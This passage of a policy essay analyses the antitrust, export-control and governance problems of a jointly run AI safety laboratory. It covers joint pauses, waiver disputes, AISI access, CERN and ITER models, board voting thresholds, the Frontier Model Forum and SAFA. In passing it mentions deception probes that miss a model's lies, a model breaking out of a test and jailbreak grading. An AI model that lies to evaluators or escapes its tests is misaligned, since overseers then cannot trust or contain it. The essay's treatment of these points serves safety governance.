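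A facility would therefore be wise to explain how it helps competition. For example, a deception detector improves the members' products, and splitting its cost leaves each member more money to spend on its own models.

### Four antitrust concerns

Felstead examines four kinds of conduct that could get cooperating developers into trouble.

**Restricting output** means agreeing to produce or sell less, and courts usually condemn it outright. For AI developers the obvious case is a joint pause. Felstead works through a 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett, under which all developers would stop work on similar models whenever one model turned out to have dangerous capabilities. The legal risk depends on what makes them stop:

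- If each developer decides for itself, under public pressure but without any commitment, the risk is small.
- If the developers sign a contract to pause, the risk is considerable.
- If they all hire the same auditor and promise to pause when it reports that anyone's model has failed, one company's failure still holds back another's product. An independent auditor with fixed tests would at least give their lawyers an argument for the rule of reason.
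- If a law requires the pause, obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

A shared facility could easily become the common auditor if A and B promised to delay their own models whenever the facility found a serious fault in C's.

**Price fixing** could begin with good intentions. Felstead imagines developers agreeing not to sell their safest models below a certain price, or not to undercut each other, so that they can all afford safety research. The way a facility is funded might raise the same concern. Members would be coordinating prices if they agreed to add the same 2% charge to every customer's bill, but not if each paid an annual fee and decided for itself how to recover the money.

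**Dividing markets** means agreeing not to compete in each other's markets, for example by leaving business customers to A and consumers to B. A facility has to divide its research, so B's scientists might study hacking while C's study biology. This is an ordinary division of labour unless the members start to treat it as an understanding that C will not sell models for security work. Felstead warns that even informal specialisation can look suspect if it reduces competition.

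**Exchanging sensitive information**, such as future prices and product plans, can weaken competition even without an agreement. A shared facility would raise this antitrust concern more often than any other because it handles unreleased models. Felstead notes that a competitor with access to such a model might infer sensitive facts from it. For example, when C's new model arrives at the laboratory, A can guess that C will release it soon. Antitrust law is thus a second reason to take the precautions that would keep rivals from racing, such as showing each developer only its own error rates.

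Competitors that share information through an intermediary can still risk breaking competition law. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a case against Atlantic City casino-hotels that used the same software to set room rates. The plaintiffs said the hotels gave it unpublished prices and occupancy figures, knew their rivals did the same, and mostly followed its recommendations. In July 2026 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, held that this could plausibly amount to an unlawful agreement. The law is unsettled, because the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas hotels a year earlier.

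Although neither case concerned safety, a laboratory that collected confidential results from three developers and recommended a release date to each would work much like the hotels' software. A laboratory that reported a miss rate and left the release date to the developer would be easier to defend.

### Joint testing and joint delay

Felstead thinks testing each other's models, sharing incident reports and building models for safety research are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. If somebody sued, most such work would probably survive the rule of reason. An agreement to delay a model is much riskier, even when the research behind it is the same.

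Suppose the laboratory tells C that the probe misses 35% of the new model's lies. C postpones the model's release by two months to find out why. C made the decision alone, so section 1 does not apply. Now suppose that A, B and C had signed an agreement beforehand not to release any model with a miss rate above 10%. The test, result and delay are the same, but the delay now follows from an agreement between competitors to limit what they sell.

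Other cases fall between these two. The laboratory might publish a recommended limit of 10%, and each member might then announce that it will comply. A plaintiff would say that the announcements amount to an agreement, while the members would say that each made its own choice. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes discussions of capabilities, release timing and the pace of innovation as carrying more antitrust risk than exchanges about particular threats or flaws. Members could lower the risk by letting a regulator set the limit, since obeying a legal requirement is safe.

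When a facility keeps its research separate from its members' release decisions, a member may learn that its model has a fault and release it anyway because its competitors won't wait. A facility that avoids antitrust trouble in this way can make precautions cheaper and faults easier to see, but its members still compete to release their models first.

### The National Cooperative Research and Production Act

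Congress passed a law for joint research in 1984, after companies complained that the threat of lawsuits was holding back American technology, and extended it in 1993 as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Its definition of a joint venture includes experiments, the systematic study of phenomena, the experimental testing of models and prototypes, and the exchange of research information. It also expressly covers "the establishment and operation of facilities" for the venture, so the definition fits a shared safety laboratory well.

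The Act offers two main protections. Courts must judge a covered venture under the rule of reason and may not condemn it outright. If the venture notifies the Justice Department and the FTC, a plaintiff who wins can recover only the actual loss instead of the three times that amount normal in antitrust cases, with costs and interest added in either case. A venture that wins may also be able to recover its lawyers' fees.

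The protection has limits. The Act's rule-of-reason clause applies to people who are making or performing a contract, so loose cooperation between researchers might fall outside it, though a facility with a signed founding agreement would have no such problem. The definition also excludes certain conduct:

- exchanging information about costs, sales or prices that the venture does not reasonably need
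- restricting how a member markets or provides its products
- dividing a market with a competitor

For this reason, Felstead doubts that the Act covers a joint pause. If A, B and C notified the government of their laboratory and also agreed to delay their models, a plaintiff could challenge the delay separately and seek $300 million. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, written for companies considering a coordinated slowdown, also describes the Act's protection as partial.

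The Act also covers organisations that develop standards, which might help the planned SAFA. The Act already provides much of what the developers need for a laboratory that only does research.

### The missing guidelines

In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines, no longer in force, on how they would judge collaboration between competitors. The guidelines set out "safety zones" in which the agencies would presume that a project was lawful. One zone covered partners whose combined market share was no more than 20%. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes.

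The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, near the end of the Biden administration. According to the newsletter aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the agencies, under new leadership, asked for public comment in February 2026 on what should replace the guidelines, and the comment period closed in May. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported on 1 July that the agencies were still revising the text. A search of the news up to 4 December found no replacement.

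Restoring the old zones would probably not help, because three leading developers are likely to have far more than 20% of the market and few others could run a comparable laboratory. A 2026 submission suggested a 25% limit for research, but A, B and C might exceed that too. Felstead therefore wants new guidelines to include a safe harbour for AI safety research, or at least a statement that the agencies will apply the rule of reason to such research.

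The European Union has a standing exemption for joint research, Regulation 2023/1066. Its introductory text, which Felstead quotes, says joint research is likely to do the most good when the partners contribute complementary skills, assets or activities. Developers with different models and methods fit that description fairly well. For competitors, the exemption applies only up to a combined market share of 25%. Above that, an agreement may still be legal, but the companies have to justify it on its own facts. The regulation also requires that all partners have access to the final results, so a facility that kept some findings from some members would need to define "results" carefully.

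### The dispute over an exemption

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow frontier model development. CBS News reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* that he wanted the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them by issuing a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

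Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver (*OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the companies did not have to wait for an exemption (*Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, Tom's Hardware).

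Lehane and Amodei may both have been right, because they were discussing different activities. Lehane meant joint safety work, which the law mostly allows, while Amodei was proposing that competitors coordinate their pace, which the law may well forbid. Felstead had raised that possibility in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), published in June after Anthropic first suggested a coordinated pause. A shared laboratory needs to do only joint safety work, so it probably does not need an exemption as long as it does not control releases.

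Others suspected that the largest companies wanted protection from competition. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to companies with shared commercial interests writing the rules behind a waiver. The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes both men. Some members of Congress had similar doubts, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

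Gomez competes with the companies he criticised, but that does not make him wrong. Regulations that are expensive to follow keep new companies out, and an exemption would let established companies cooperate more closely. As aicentral points out, a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences whether a rival's model can pass it. One of the Chamber's experts recalled a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards.

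How far the suspicion applies to a shared laboratory depends on what it controls. If the laboratory publishes its detector and admits smaller developers, outsiders benefit. But if customers start to require a certificate that only members can get, a fourth developer, D, could lose sales no matter how safe its model is.

### What officials and plaintiffs did next

The officials who spoke in September mostly thought existing law was enough. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under Biden, said legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said there was "no AI exemption from laws already on the books". Mondaq reports both remarks.

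Stanley Woodward, the senior Justice Department official then in charge of antitrust, was more encouraging. On 17 September he said the administration was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern and said none had asked for a meeting. Perfil reported his remarks in *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, a Bloomberg story in Spanish.

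Woodward had in mind a 2014 joint statement in which the two agencies said that properly designed exchanges of cyber-threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covers technical material, such as an attack's signature or a way to block it. By analogy, a facility's members could probably exchange a report on how a model broke out of a test. The analogy is weaker for the miss rate of C's unreleased model, because rivals would learn something about a future product from it.

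Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that by 7 October AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The request went well beyond a narrow waiver for conversations. In November, most of the Chamber's experts still opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies.

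On 3 December the Justice Department published a memo on how companies should manage their use of AI. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that the memo covers internal controls and criminal liability and creates no new legal obligations. She mentions no antitrust safe harbour. The officials' reassurances have therefore remained largely informal, and a new head of the Antitrust Division could take another view. President Trump nominated Adam Candeub for the post in July.

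On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California on behalf of all subscribers. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mainly through public statements on 12 September, and that this makes their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

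The plaintiffs face at least two obstacles. They must show an actual agreement, and executives who praise each other's proposals in public have not necessarily made one. They must also show that they were harmed. In another case described by The Legal 500, a judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google's deals had held back innovation in search, because the consumers had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have been available. AI subscribers may find it just as hard to prove what they would have gained from faster AI development.

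Even a weak lawsuit takes time and money to defend. This one challenges a slowdown, not joint research, but lawyers for A, B and C would probably still want any founding agreement to state plainly that each member decides alone when to release its models.

### Ways to reduce the legal risk

Developers have several ways to get more legal certainty, and they protect against different things.

| Route | Who must act | What the facility gains | What remains uncertain |
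|---|---|---|---|
| Notification under the 1993 Act | The members | Actual damages only; the rule of reason for covered research | Joint delays and other excluded conduct |
| Business review letter or FTC advisory opinion | One agency, at the members' request | The agency's view of a specific plan | Private and state lawsuits |
| New guidelines or a policy statement | Both agencies | A general framework, possibly with a safe harbour | Private and state lawsuits; later withdrawal |
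| Amendment of the 1993 Act | Congress | Protection for some safety pauses | Which events would justify a pause |
| Exemption for sharing risk information | Congress | No antitrust liability for the exchanges it covers | Anything outside its definitions |

The first two routes are available now. A business review letter would suit a facility well, because members could describe the laboratory's information rules in detail and learn what the Justice Department thought of them. The letter would not bind a private plaintiff, although courts may find agency guidance persuasive, according to Mondaq. Miller, a lawyer in private practice, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

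Felstead's amendment to the 1993 Act would permit pauses that address a demonstrated risk and follow a transparent, reviewable process with a time limit. He also supports a draft bill from the Law Reform Institute that would exempt exchanges of information or assistance about "frontier model risk". The bill is modeled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which let companies exchange information about cyber threats without violating antitrust law.

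An exemption for exchanging information would suit a laboratory better than permission to pause, and it is easier to justify because it leaves release decisions to each company. But the definition of a risk matters a great deal, because if it included any fact about what a model can do, competitors could use the exemption to exchange most of their product plans.

### Washington and the British testers

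A facility that complies with antitrust law could still suddenly lose its models. Two government bodies already test frontier models and would be natural partners for it: Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. AISI was set up in 2023 and relies on developers to lend it unreleased models voluntarily. By mid-2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of frontier models, many of them before release, according to aicentral, which uses CAISI's former name.

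In September 2026 the American government interrupted AISI's access. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, summarises what Politico and Bloomberg reported:

1. Anthropic announced a model called Mythos 5.1 for a set of American organisations only and did not give it to AISI. The company said it was working with the government to give more partners access.
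2. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director.
3. An American official explained that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also said that this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".
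4. The next day a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. AISI's director acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's model.

Anthropic had not given AISI a reason for withholding Mythos 5.1, according to Bloomberg reporting carried by NDTV Profit.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its decision, so developers could again give AISI early access (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the change the next day and credited it to a recent summit with King Charles III. When Bloomberg asked whether the change would last, he said he was confident that AISI could test the latest models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

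At least 17 days passed between the first report of the request and the first report of its reversal. Pre-release testing can last less than a week, so a developer can release a finished model before two governments settle a disagreement.

The White House seems to have needed only a request to the developers, not a legal order, because AISI had no right to the models. The two countries are also close allies, and the request does not appear to have come from distrust of AISI's staff. A laboratory that included rival states could rely on far less goodwill.

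The American reason has some merit. If a new model can find flaws in government software, the government will want to repair them before more people use the model. But that justifies only a short head start, and the reported request set no time limit. Every other government could also make the same argument. If Britain insisted on testing C's model first because C was British, the laboratory would have to wait for both governments before it could compare anything.

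### When the rule is about nationality

Bloomberg reported that earlier in 2026 the American government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A restriction based on nationality would still apply if the laboratory moved to the United States. Under existing American export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country already counts as an export to that person's home country, although permanent residents are exempt. Holland & Knight lists export controls among the risks that cooperating developers would have to manage.

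Such a rule would disrupt an international staff. Suppose the laboratory has 30 scientists, 10 of them American. It needs a team of six to study the internals of A's model and a separate team of six to repeat the experiment. If only Americans may use the model, the laboratory is two people short and has to give up the independent check or hire more Americans. If the rule also covers B's model and each model has its own teams, the laboratory needs 24 Americans. The 20 scientists who aren't American can work only on C's model, and some of the best will leave.

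Guarded rooms and protected processors stop people from copying a shared model's weights, but they do not satisfy a ban on releasing the model to foreigners, which can cover even people who only ask it questions. The laboratory could let American staff run the experiment and share only the error rates with everyone else, but the other scientists would then have to trust results they could not reproduce, which is a poor basis for an international laboratory.

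### Would a treaty, a host agreement or cleared staff prevent a repeat?

A treaty between the governments could oblige each to let its developers supply the laboratory. If one had been in force in September, Britain would have had a legal right to complain, and Washington would have had to break a formal promise instead of just making a request. But states usually insist on an exception for national security, which is the reason Washington gave, and they can withdraw, as the United States did from the WHO. A treaty also takes years to negotiate. NDTV Profit notes that Trump has rejected calls for a coordinated global approach to regulating AI, so he is unlikely to want a treaty soon.

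A host-country agreement is a contract between an institution and the state where it is located. It can guarantee visas for foreign scientists and bar local officials from entering the building or seizing its equipment. But it binds only the host, so if the laboratory were in London, Britain could promise it every protection and still be unable to deliver A's model. An agreement with the United States would be more useful, because the same government would be responsible for both the laboratory and its American members. The agreement could list the foreign scientists who may work with American models. But the other countries would then depend even more on Washington's goodwill.

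Security clearance addresses the fear that a scientist will leak or misuse what they see. It would not have helped in September, because the White House objected to the timing of AISI's access to the models and had raised no concern about its testers. Clearance might help with a nationality rule, but only if the rule exempted cleared foreigners from friendly countries.

A narrower agreement might work better than any of these alone. CAISI could have the right to examine each new American model first for a fixed period, say ten working days. The laboratory would then receive the model unless a named official objected in writing. This would meet the American demand to go first, and the deadline would prevent a request from delaying access indefinitely. The government could still object every time, but it would have to give its reasons.

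The security measures that protect a model also make it easier to withdraw. If A's weights stay on A's own machines, a call from the White House can end the experiment within the hour. If the laboratory holds a copy, the scientists can finish their work, but A and its government will be more reluctant to lend the model. One compromise is for a team in each country to run the same program on the models it is allowed to see. In September, an American team could have tested A's and B's models while a British team tested C's, and the two could have exchanged error rates if the US government had allowed the numbers to leave the country.

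## Who owns the facility and who decides

The facility's owner hires the teams, chooses the program they run and decides what happens when a member refuses to lend a model. An American team and a British team can't exchange error rates until those decisions are made. Governments can offer tax money and legal powers, while developers have the models and many of the people who understand them, so every possible owner lacks something another could supply.

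### Four possible owners

States could own the facility under a treaty, as they own CERN and ITER. This would be a stricter version of the AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues proposed, which also allowed companies and civil society to take part.

The United States, its allies and private companies could own the facility jointly. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, outlines such a partnership for training frontier models. He argues that it could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than a project led by large technology companies or a single state. The partnership would start with a pilot, receive more money depending on the results, and later absorb the remaining frontier projects. A shared safety laboratory could also start with a pilot and grow depending on the results, but its members would keep their own programmes.

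Developers could also run the facility themselves. They already have one joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, and are planning another, SAFA.

The fourth possible owner is a group of middle powers, meaning countries with some economic and diplomatic weight but less than the United States or China. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr argue that such countries should act together, in a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and members of the European Union could pool money for safety research and share testing facilities. They could also refuse to let a developer sell in their combined markets until it accepts pre-release testing and independent audits.

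The table adapts the four designs to a safety laboratory. The entries on votes, staff and exit are what each kind of owner would probably choose, not terms from the proposals.

| | States under a treaty | US, allies and companies | Developers | Middle powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any state that joins | Allied governments and chosen companies | Frontier developers | States with few frontier developers |
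| Money | Shares fixed by treaty | Public and company money, growing after a pilot | Company dues | National budgets and existing institutes |
| Votes | One per state, or by contribution | By negotiation; Washington would want a veto | By company, perhaps with independent directors | One per state |
| Staff | The laboratory's own | Its own and loaned, many with security clearance | Mostly on loan from members | From national institutes |
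| Control of materials | Developers, unless a contract or law obliges them to lend | Governments and companies together | Each developer | Developers, who lend in return for market access |
| Exit | After notice, with debts still due | Hard once members have pooled chips and sites | Easy | Easy for a state; a developer can leave the market |

The designs differ most in who controls the materials. In a laboratory owned by states or middle powers, the council members who vote on what to study do not own the materials. They could decide unanimously to study a developer's newest model, and the developer could still decline to lend it. A facility run by developers avoids this problem, but its members would decide how closely to examine themselves.

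LaForge and Orr propose using market access as leverage. Suppose developer A earns 100 units a year from sales and expects testing before release to cost it 2. A country that accounts for 1 unit of those sales cannot make A accept the tests, because A would lose less by leaving that market than by testing. Fifteen such countries acting together can, since leaving would cost A 15. They would lose A's models too, so their threat to shut A out is believable only if their companies and hospitals have an acceptable alternative. Market access also gives countries no leverage over a model its developer never sells, such as the internal research model that OpenAI blamed for most of the Hugging Face breach.

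Middle powers have begun to work together, though on simpler things than a shared laboratory. According to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*, representatives of 21 countries signed a statement calling for controls on frontier models and for developers to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess risks. Nine more countries followed, but neither the United States nor China signed. When several leaders discussed next steps on 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot programme for sharing reports of incidents and near misses.

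Some developers have agreed to outside testing without any threat to their sales. Anthropic and OpenAI signed November's Paris call, which commits them to allow some independent testing. Google and Meta did not sign, and BetaKit reported that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the pledges.

### CERN and ITER as tests

CERN's founding convention of 1953 gives every member state one vote on the council that governs the laboratory. A simple majority settles most questions, but the budget needs a two-thirds majority. Members pay according to their national income, and none has to pay more than a quarter of the total. Germany pays about a fifth of the budget and has one vote, the same as a country that pays less than a hundredth.

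ITER has seven members: China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Under their 2006 agreement, the European Union, which hosts the reactor, bears about 45% of the construction cost and the others about 9% each. They contribute mostly by delivering parts. The project credits each part at a value agreed in advance, so the member that makes it bears any extra cost. The most important decisions must be unanimous. On other matters, the members seek consensus and use weighted votes if they can't reach it.

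Neither voting system transfers easily to AI. If 25 states each had one vote in an AI laboratory, the country where A and B are based would have 4% of the votes. In September, Washington stopped its developers from lending models to a close ally's testers. A government that did that is unlikely to let 24 others decide who studies those models. Requiring unanimity, as ITER does, would reassure that government, but it would also let any member block an experiment that embarrassed one of its own companies.

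Contributions in kind are also harder to value. ITER's members could agree on a price for a magnet because they knew its specification and would use it for one purpose. A frontier model might lose much of its value to the laboratory within months if its developer releases a better one. The members would have to keep revising its value or, more simply, count only money and computing time towards their shares and cover model access in a separate contract.

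CERN's convention forbids work for military requirements and obliges the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. The ban concerns the purpose of the work, so an AI laboratory could easily copy it by refusing commissions from armed forces. However, a hacking test that the staff designed to protect hospitals would still interest an attacker. CERN can publish openly because knowledge about the Higgs boson is of little use to a weapons designer, whereas an AI laboratory that published everything would release some of its most hazardous results.

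ITER's rules on intellectual property look more useful, because they separate what members bring from what they create together. A member owns the inventions it makes for the project but must license them to other members, free of charge for publicly funded fusion research and on equal terms for commercial fusion. It has a similar duty to license older inventions built into the parts it supplies. Trade secrets it already had are better protected, and it can ask for payment for them.

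Under such rules, B would keep its deception probe, A and C could use it free of charge in joint research, and A's training recipe would remain A's secret. But research is harder to separate from commercial use in AI than in fusion, where nobody sells electricity from a reactor yet. For example, C might use the probe to study a model and sell the same model a few days later. A facility could avoid disputes over what counts as research by letting members use any jointly developed safety tool on any of their own models, while the inventor keeps the right to sell the tool to others.

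The rules for leaving differ too. A CERN member can leave after giving notice, as Spain did in 1969 before rejoining in 1983. ITER's members could not withdraw during the first ten years, and a member that leaves still owes its share of the construction cost. This suits a reactor that is useless if a seventh of its parts never arrive. A developer that left an AI laboratory would take its current model with it, and a financial penalty might not deter it. The members should therefore agree on what happens to unfinished work. If C left on learning that the probe missed 35% of its model's lies, the founding agreement could oblige C to keep that version of the model available for six months so that a second team could check the figure.

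The two projects also treated Russia differently after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. CERN, where Russia was not a member, let its cooperation agreement with the country expire in November 2024. ITER kept Russia, partly because it needed Russian components and partly because its treaty makes it hard to remove a member. Rival states can evidently keep sharing a laboratory through a serious conflict, but ITER's members give up little by sharing fusion power, which is decades from the market. Members of a shared AI facility would probably give up more, because frontier models already earn their developers billions and can break into computers.

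A safety laboratory could also start work sooner than ITER. ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006, and in 2024 its managers postponed the start of research operations to 2034. A fusion reactor has to be large to be useful, but a safety laboratory could begin with rented computers and a dozen researchers, so its members would not need to settle thirty years of contributions before it opens.

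### Raising investments in step

Starting small would also help members that do not trust each other. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that states could build trust in a joint project by raising their investments at the same pace.

Suppose two governments each plan to contribute £630 million. If one pays everything at once and the other then backs out, the first is left to fund the whole project. They could instead pay in six rounds of £10 million, £20 million, £40 million, £80 million, £160 million and £320 million, starting each round only after both have paid for the last. If one government fails to pay in the first round, the other has risked only £10 million. Before the final £320 million round, each has seen the other pay £310 million. Belfield's partnership would grow similarly, with investment depending on what the pilot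 project achieves.

The method works less well for models, because members cannot match each other's contributions exactly. If member A lends a new model and member B an old one, A may reasonably feel that B has not done its part. A government can also stop paying when its partner does, but it cannot take back what the partner's scientists have already learned. The early rounds should therefore involve money, computing and old models, which the members can bear to lose.

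Sastry and colleagues doubt that any governance plan would satisfy all the parties, and the division of votes shows why. If one state among ten members pays 60% of the budget, it will want 60% of the votes, but then the other nine could never outvote it. With equal votes, that state would pay for most of the facility and have only a tenth of the votes. Requiring unanimity would protect both the largest funder and the smaller members, but any one of them could then block every decision. No voting formula removes this conflict, though members can reduce it by using different rules for different decisions.

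### How many votes a decision should need

The number of votes required to pass a decision can matter more than the number each member holds. Suppose developers A and B each have four votes on a board, and a bloc of independent directors has two. If a decision needs six votes, any two of the three can pass it, but none can alone. All three therefore have equal power, although A and B each have twice as many votes as the independents.

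If a decision needs seven votes, A and the independents can't pass it together, because they have only six. A and B still can, so the independents' fifth of the votes can't affect the outcome. The same is true if a decision needs eight votes. If it needs nine, every bloc has a veto.

| Votes needed | Who can pass a decision | Power of the independents |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Any two blocs | The same as A's or B's |
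| 7 or 8 | A and B together | None |
| 9 or 10 | Only all three | A veto, which A and B also have |

A founding agreement could therefore reserve a fifth of the seats for independent directors without giving them any power over decisions. Developers might even present raising the required majority from six votes to seven as a safeguard, since a larger majority sounds more cautious.

Requiring six votes would work well for questions that divide A and B, such as whose model the staff should test first, because the independents would settle the matter. It would not work when A and B agree against everybody else. Both might want to keep out a new competitor or cut the budget of a team that has embarrassed them, and they have eight votes between them. For those decisions, the board could require that the six votes include the independents' two. The independents could then stop A and B from acting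 without them, but neither A nor B could block a decision that the other supports with the independents.

This works only if the independents vote together. If they vote separately, B needs to win over only one of them to stop a proposal that A supports. The independents also lose their power if A and B can dismiss them. An outside body should therefore appoint them for fixed terms, and removing one should require the consent of the other independents. One precedent is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American brokerage firms. Its members are the firms, but its by-laws require more governors from the public than from the industry.

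New members change the balance again. If C joins with two votes, the board has twelve votes and a majority is seven. A and the independents hold six, so they can no longer pass anything without B or C. The board should redo this calculation every time it admits a member.

Formal votes also don't reflect a member's power to leave. If member A pays half the budget and has the strongest model, it can lose a vote and still get its way by threatening to leave. The facility could ask each member to pay two years' dues in advance, which would give it time to replace A's money, but it has no similar way to secure access to A's future models. So even a carefully designed board would depend on A having a reason to stay, such as a customer or a law that requires the facility's tests.

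### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It is the closest thing developers have to a joint body today. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* lists four tasks for it: advancing safety research, identifying good practice, sharing knowledge with governments and researchers, and supporting the use of AI on major social problems.

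The same announcement introduced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, financed by the four companies, two foundations, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn. The fund was meant to pay independent researchers at universities, research institutes and start-ups, mainly to develop new ways to test models for dangerous abilities. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, would administer the grants with advice from independent experts, company experts and experienced grantmakers. The companies therefore gave up direct control of the money, though the sum is much smaller than what OpenAI alone promised the British biosecurity lab.

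In 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, attacks on them and capabilities that could cause serious harm. Such an agreement lets one member warn another about a new way to get around a model's safeguards before attackers try it on the second member's model.

Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports on the Forum's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which is open for comment until 21 December 2026. A common scale would also help a joint laboratory, since A, B and C would have to agree on what counts as a serious fault before they could compare their models. But the Forum has spent three years on definitions, grants and sharing information. That may be all its members want from it, or all they could agree on.

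### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

SAFA grew out of a proposal that gave the government a larger role. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American-led standards body modelled on FINRA. It would test frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published their own plans. *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three men wanted independent testing and an American-led body but disagreed about the US government's role in it. Later that month, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* still suggested that the industry and the administration might soon agree on such a regulator.

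李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information, that the White House had drafted an executive order for a joint public-private regulator. The work stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new rules. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach agreement within the industry before the government did more.

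The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies began their discussions before Amodei's public call for coordination on 12 September. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to launch the body, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027.

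李 lists four planned functions:

- supporting tests by outsiders before a model's release
- setting rules on how developers report safety and security incidents
- working out how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- certifying independent auditors

None of these is research. Whether SAFA should also test models itself was still an open question. Some of the working group doubted that CAISI had the resources to test increasingly complicated models and wanted SAFA to add further tests. The group had not settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

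Whether a SAFA would test models or only write standards matters for a shared safety-research facility. A SAFA that tested models would need staff, computing and access to unreleased models, which are most of what a joint laboratory needs, while one that only wrote standards could manage with a small office. Hassabis had the first kind in mind when he asked for substantial funding, mostly from industry, to attract technical talent and pay for large-scale testing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

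Membership was also undecided. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected in the first round of assessments, though SAFA's standards might cover them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would set the benchmarks for deciding which models need assessing, so its founders would help decide whether their competitors' models were assessed.

Some people in the industry worry that the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) could become a barrier to new competitors and leave developers of open models without a say in the standards. Aidan Gomez of Cohere accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel". A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum complained to The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another organisation, which may not solve the problem. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI,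 Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that Bill Gates has said self-regulation is not enough for AI.

The comparison with FINRA supports Gates. US law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine a firm or expel it from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules. SAFA would have no government supervisor, and Stan reports that its enforcement powers "have not been set out". If membership is voluntary, a developer that dislikes a finding can resign with little loss except some damage to its reputation.

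Amodei seems to accept part of this objection. In a 30 November essay, he argued that only a law can make every developer comply, because a voluntary arrangement fails as soon as one company breaks it. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman asked for common standards so that careful developers would not fall behind, according to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026).

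Under the White House accord, each company aims to have an independent committee of its own board review its compliance by 31 January 2027, Reuters reported. Each committee would supervise only its own company, so the accord would still leave no one to make decisions for all of them.

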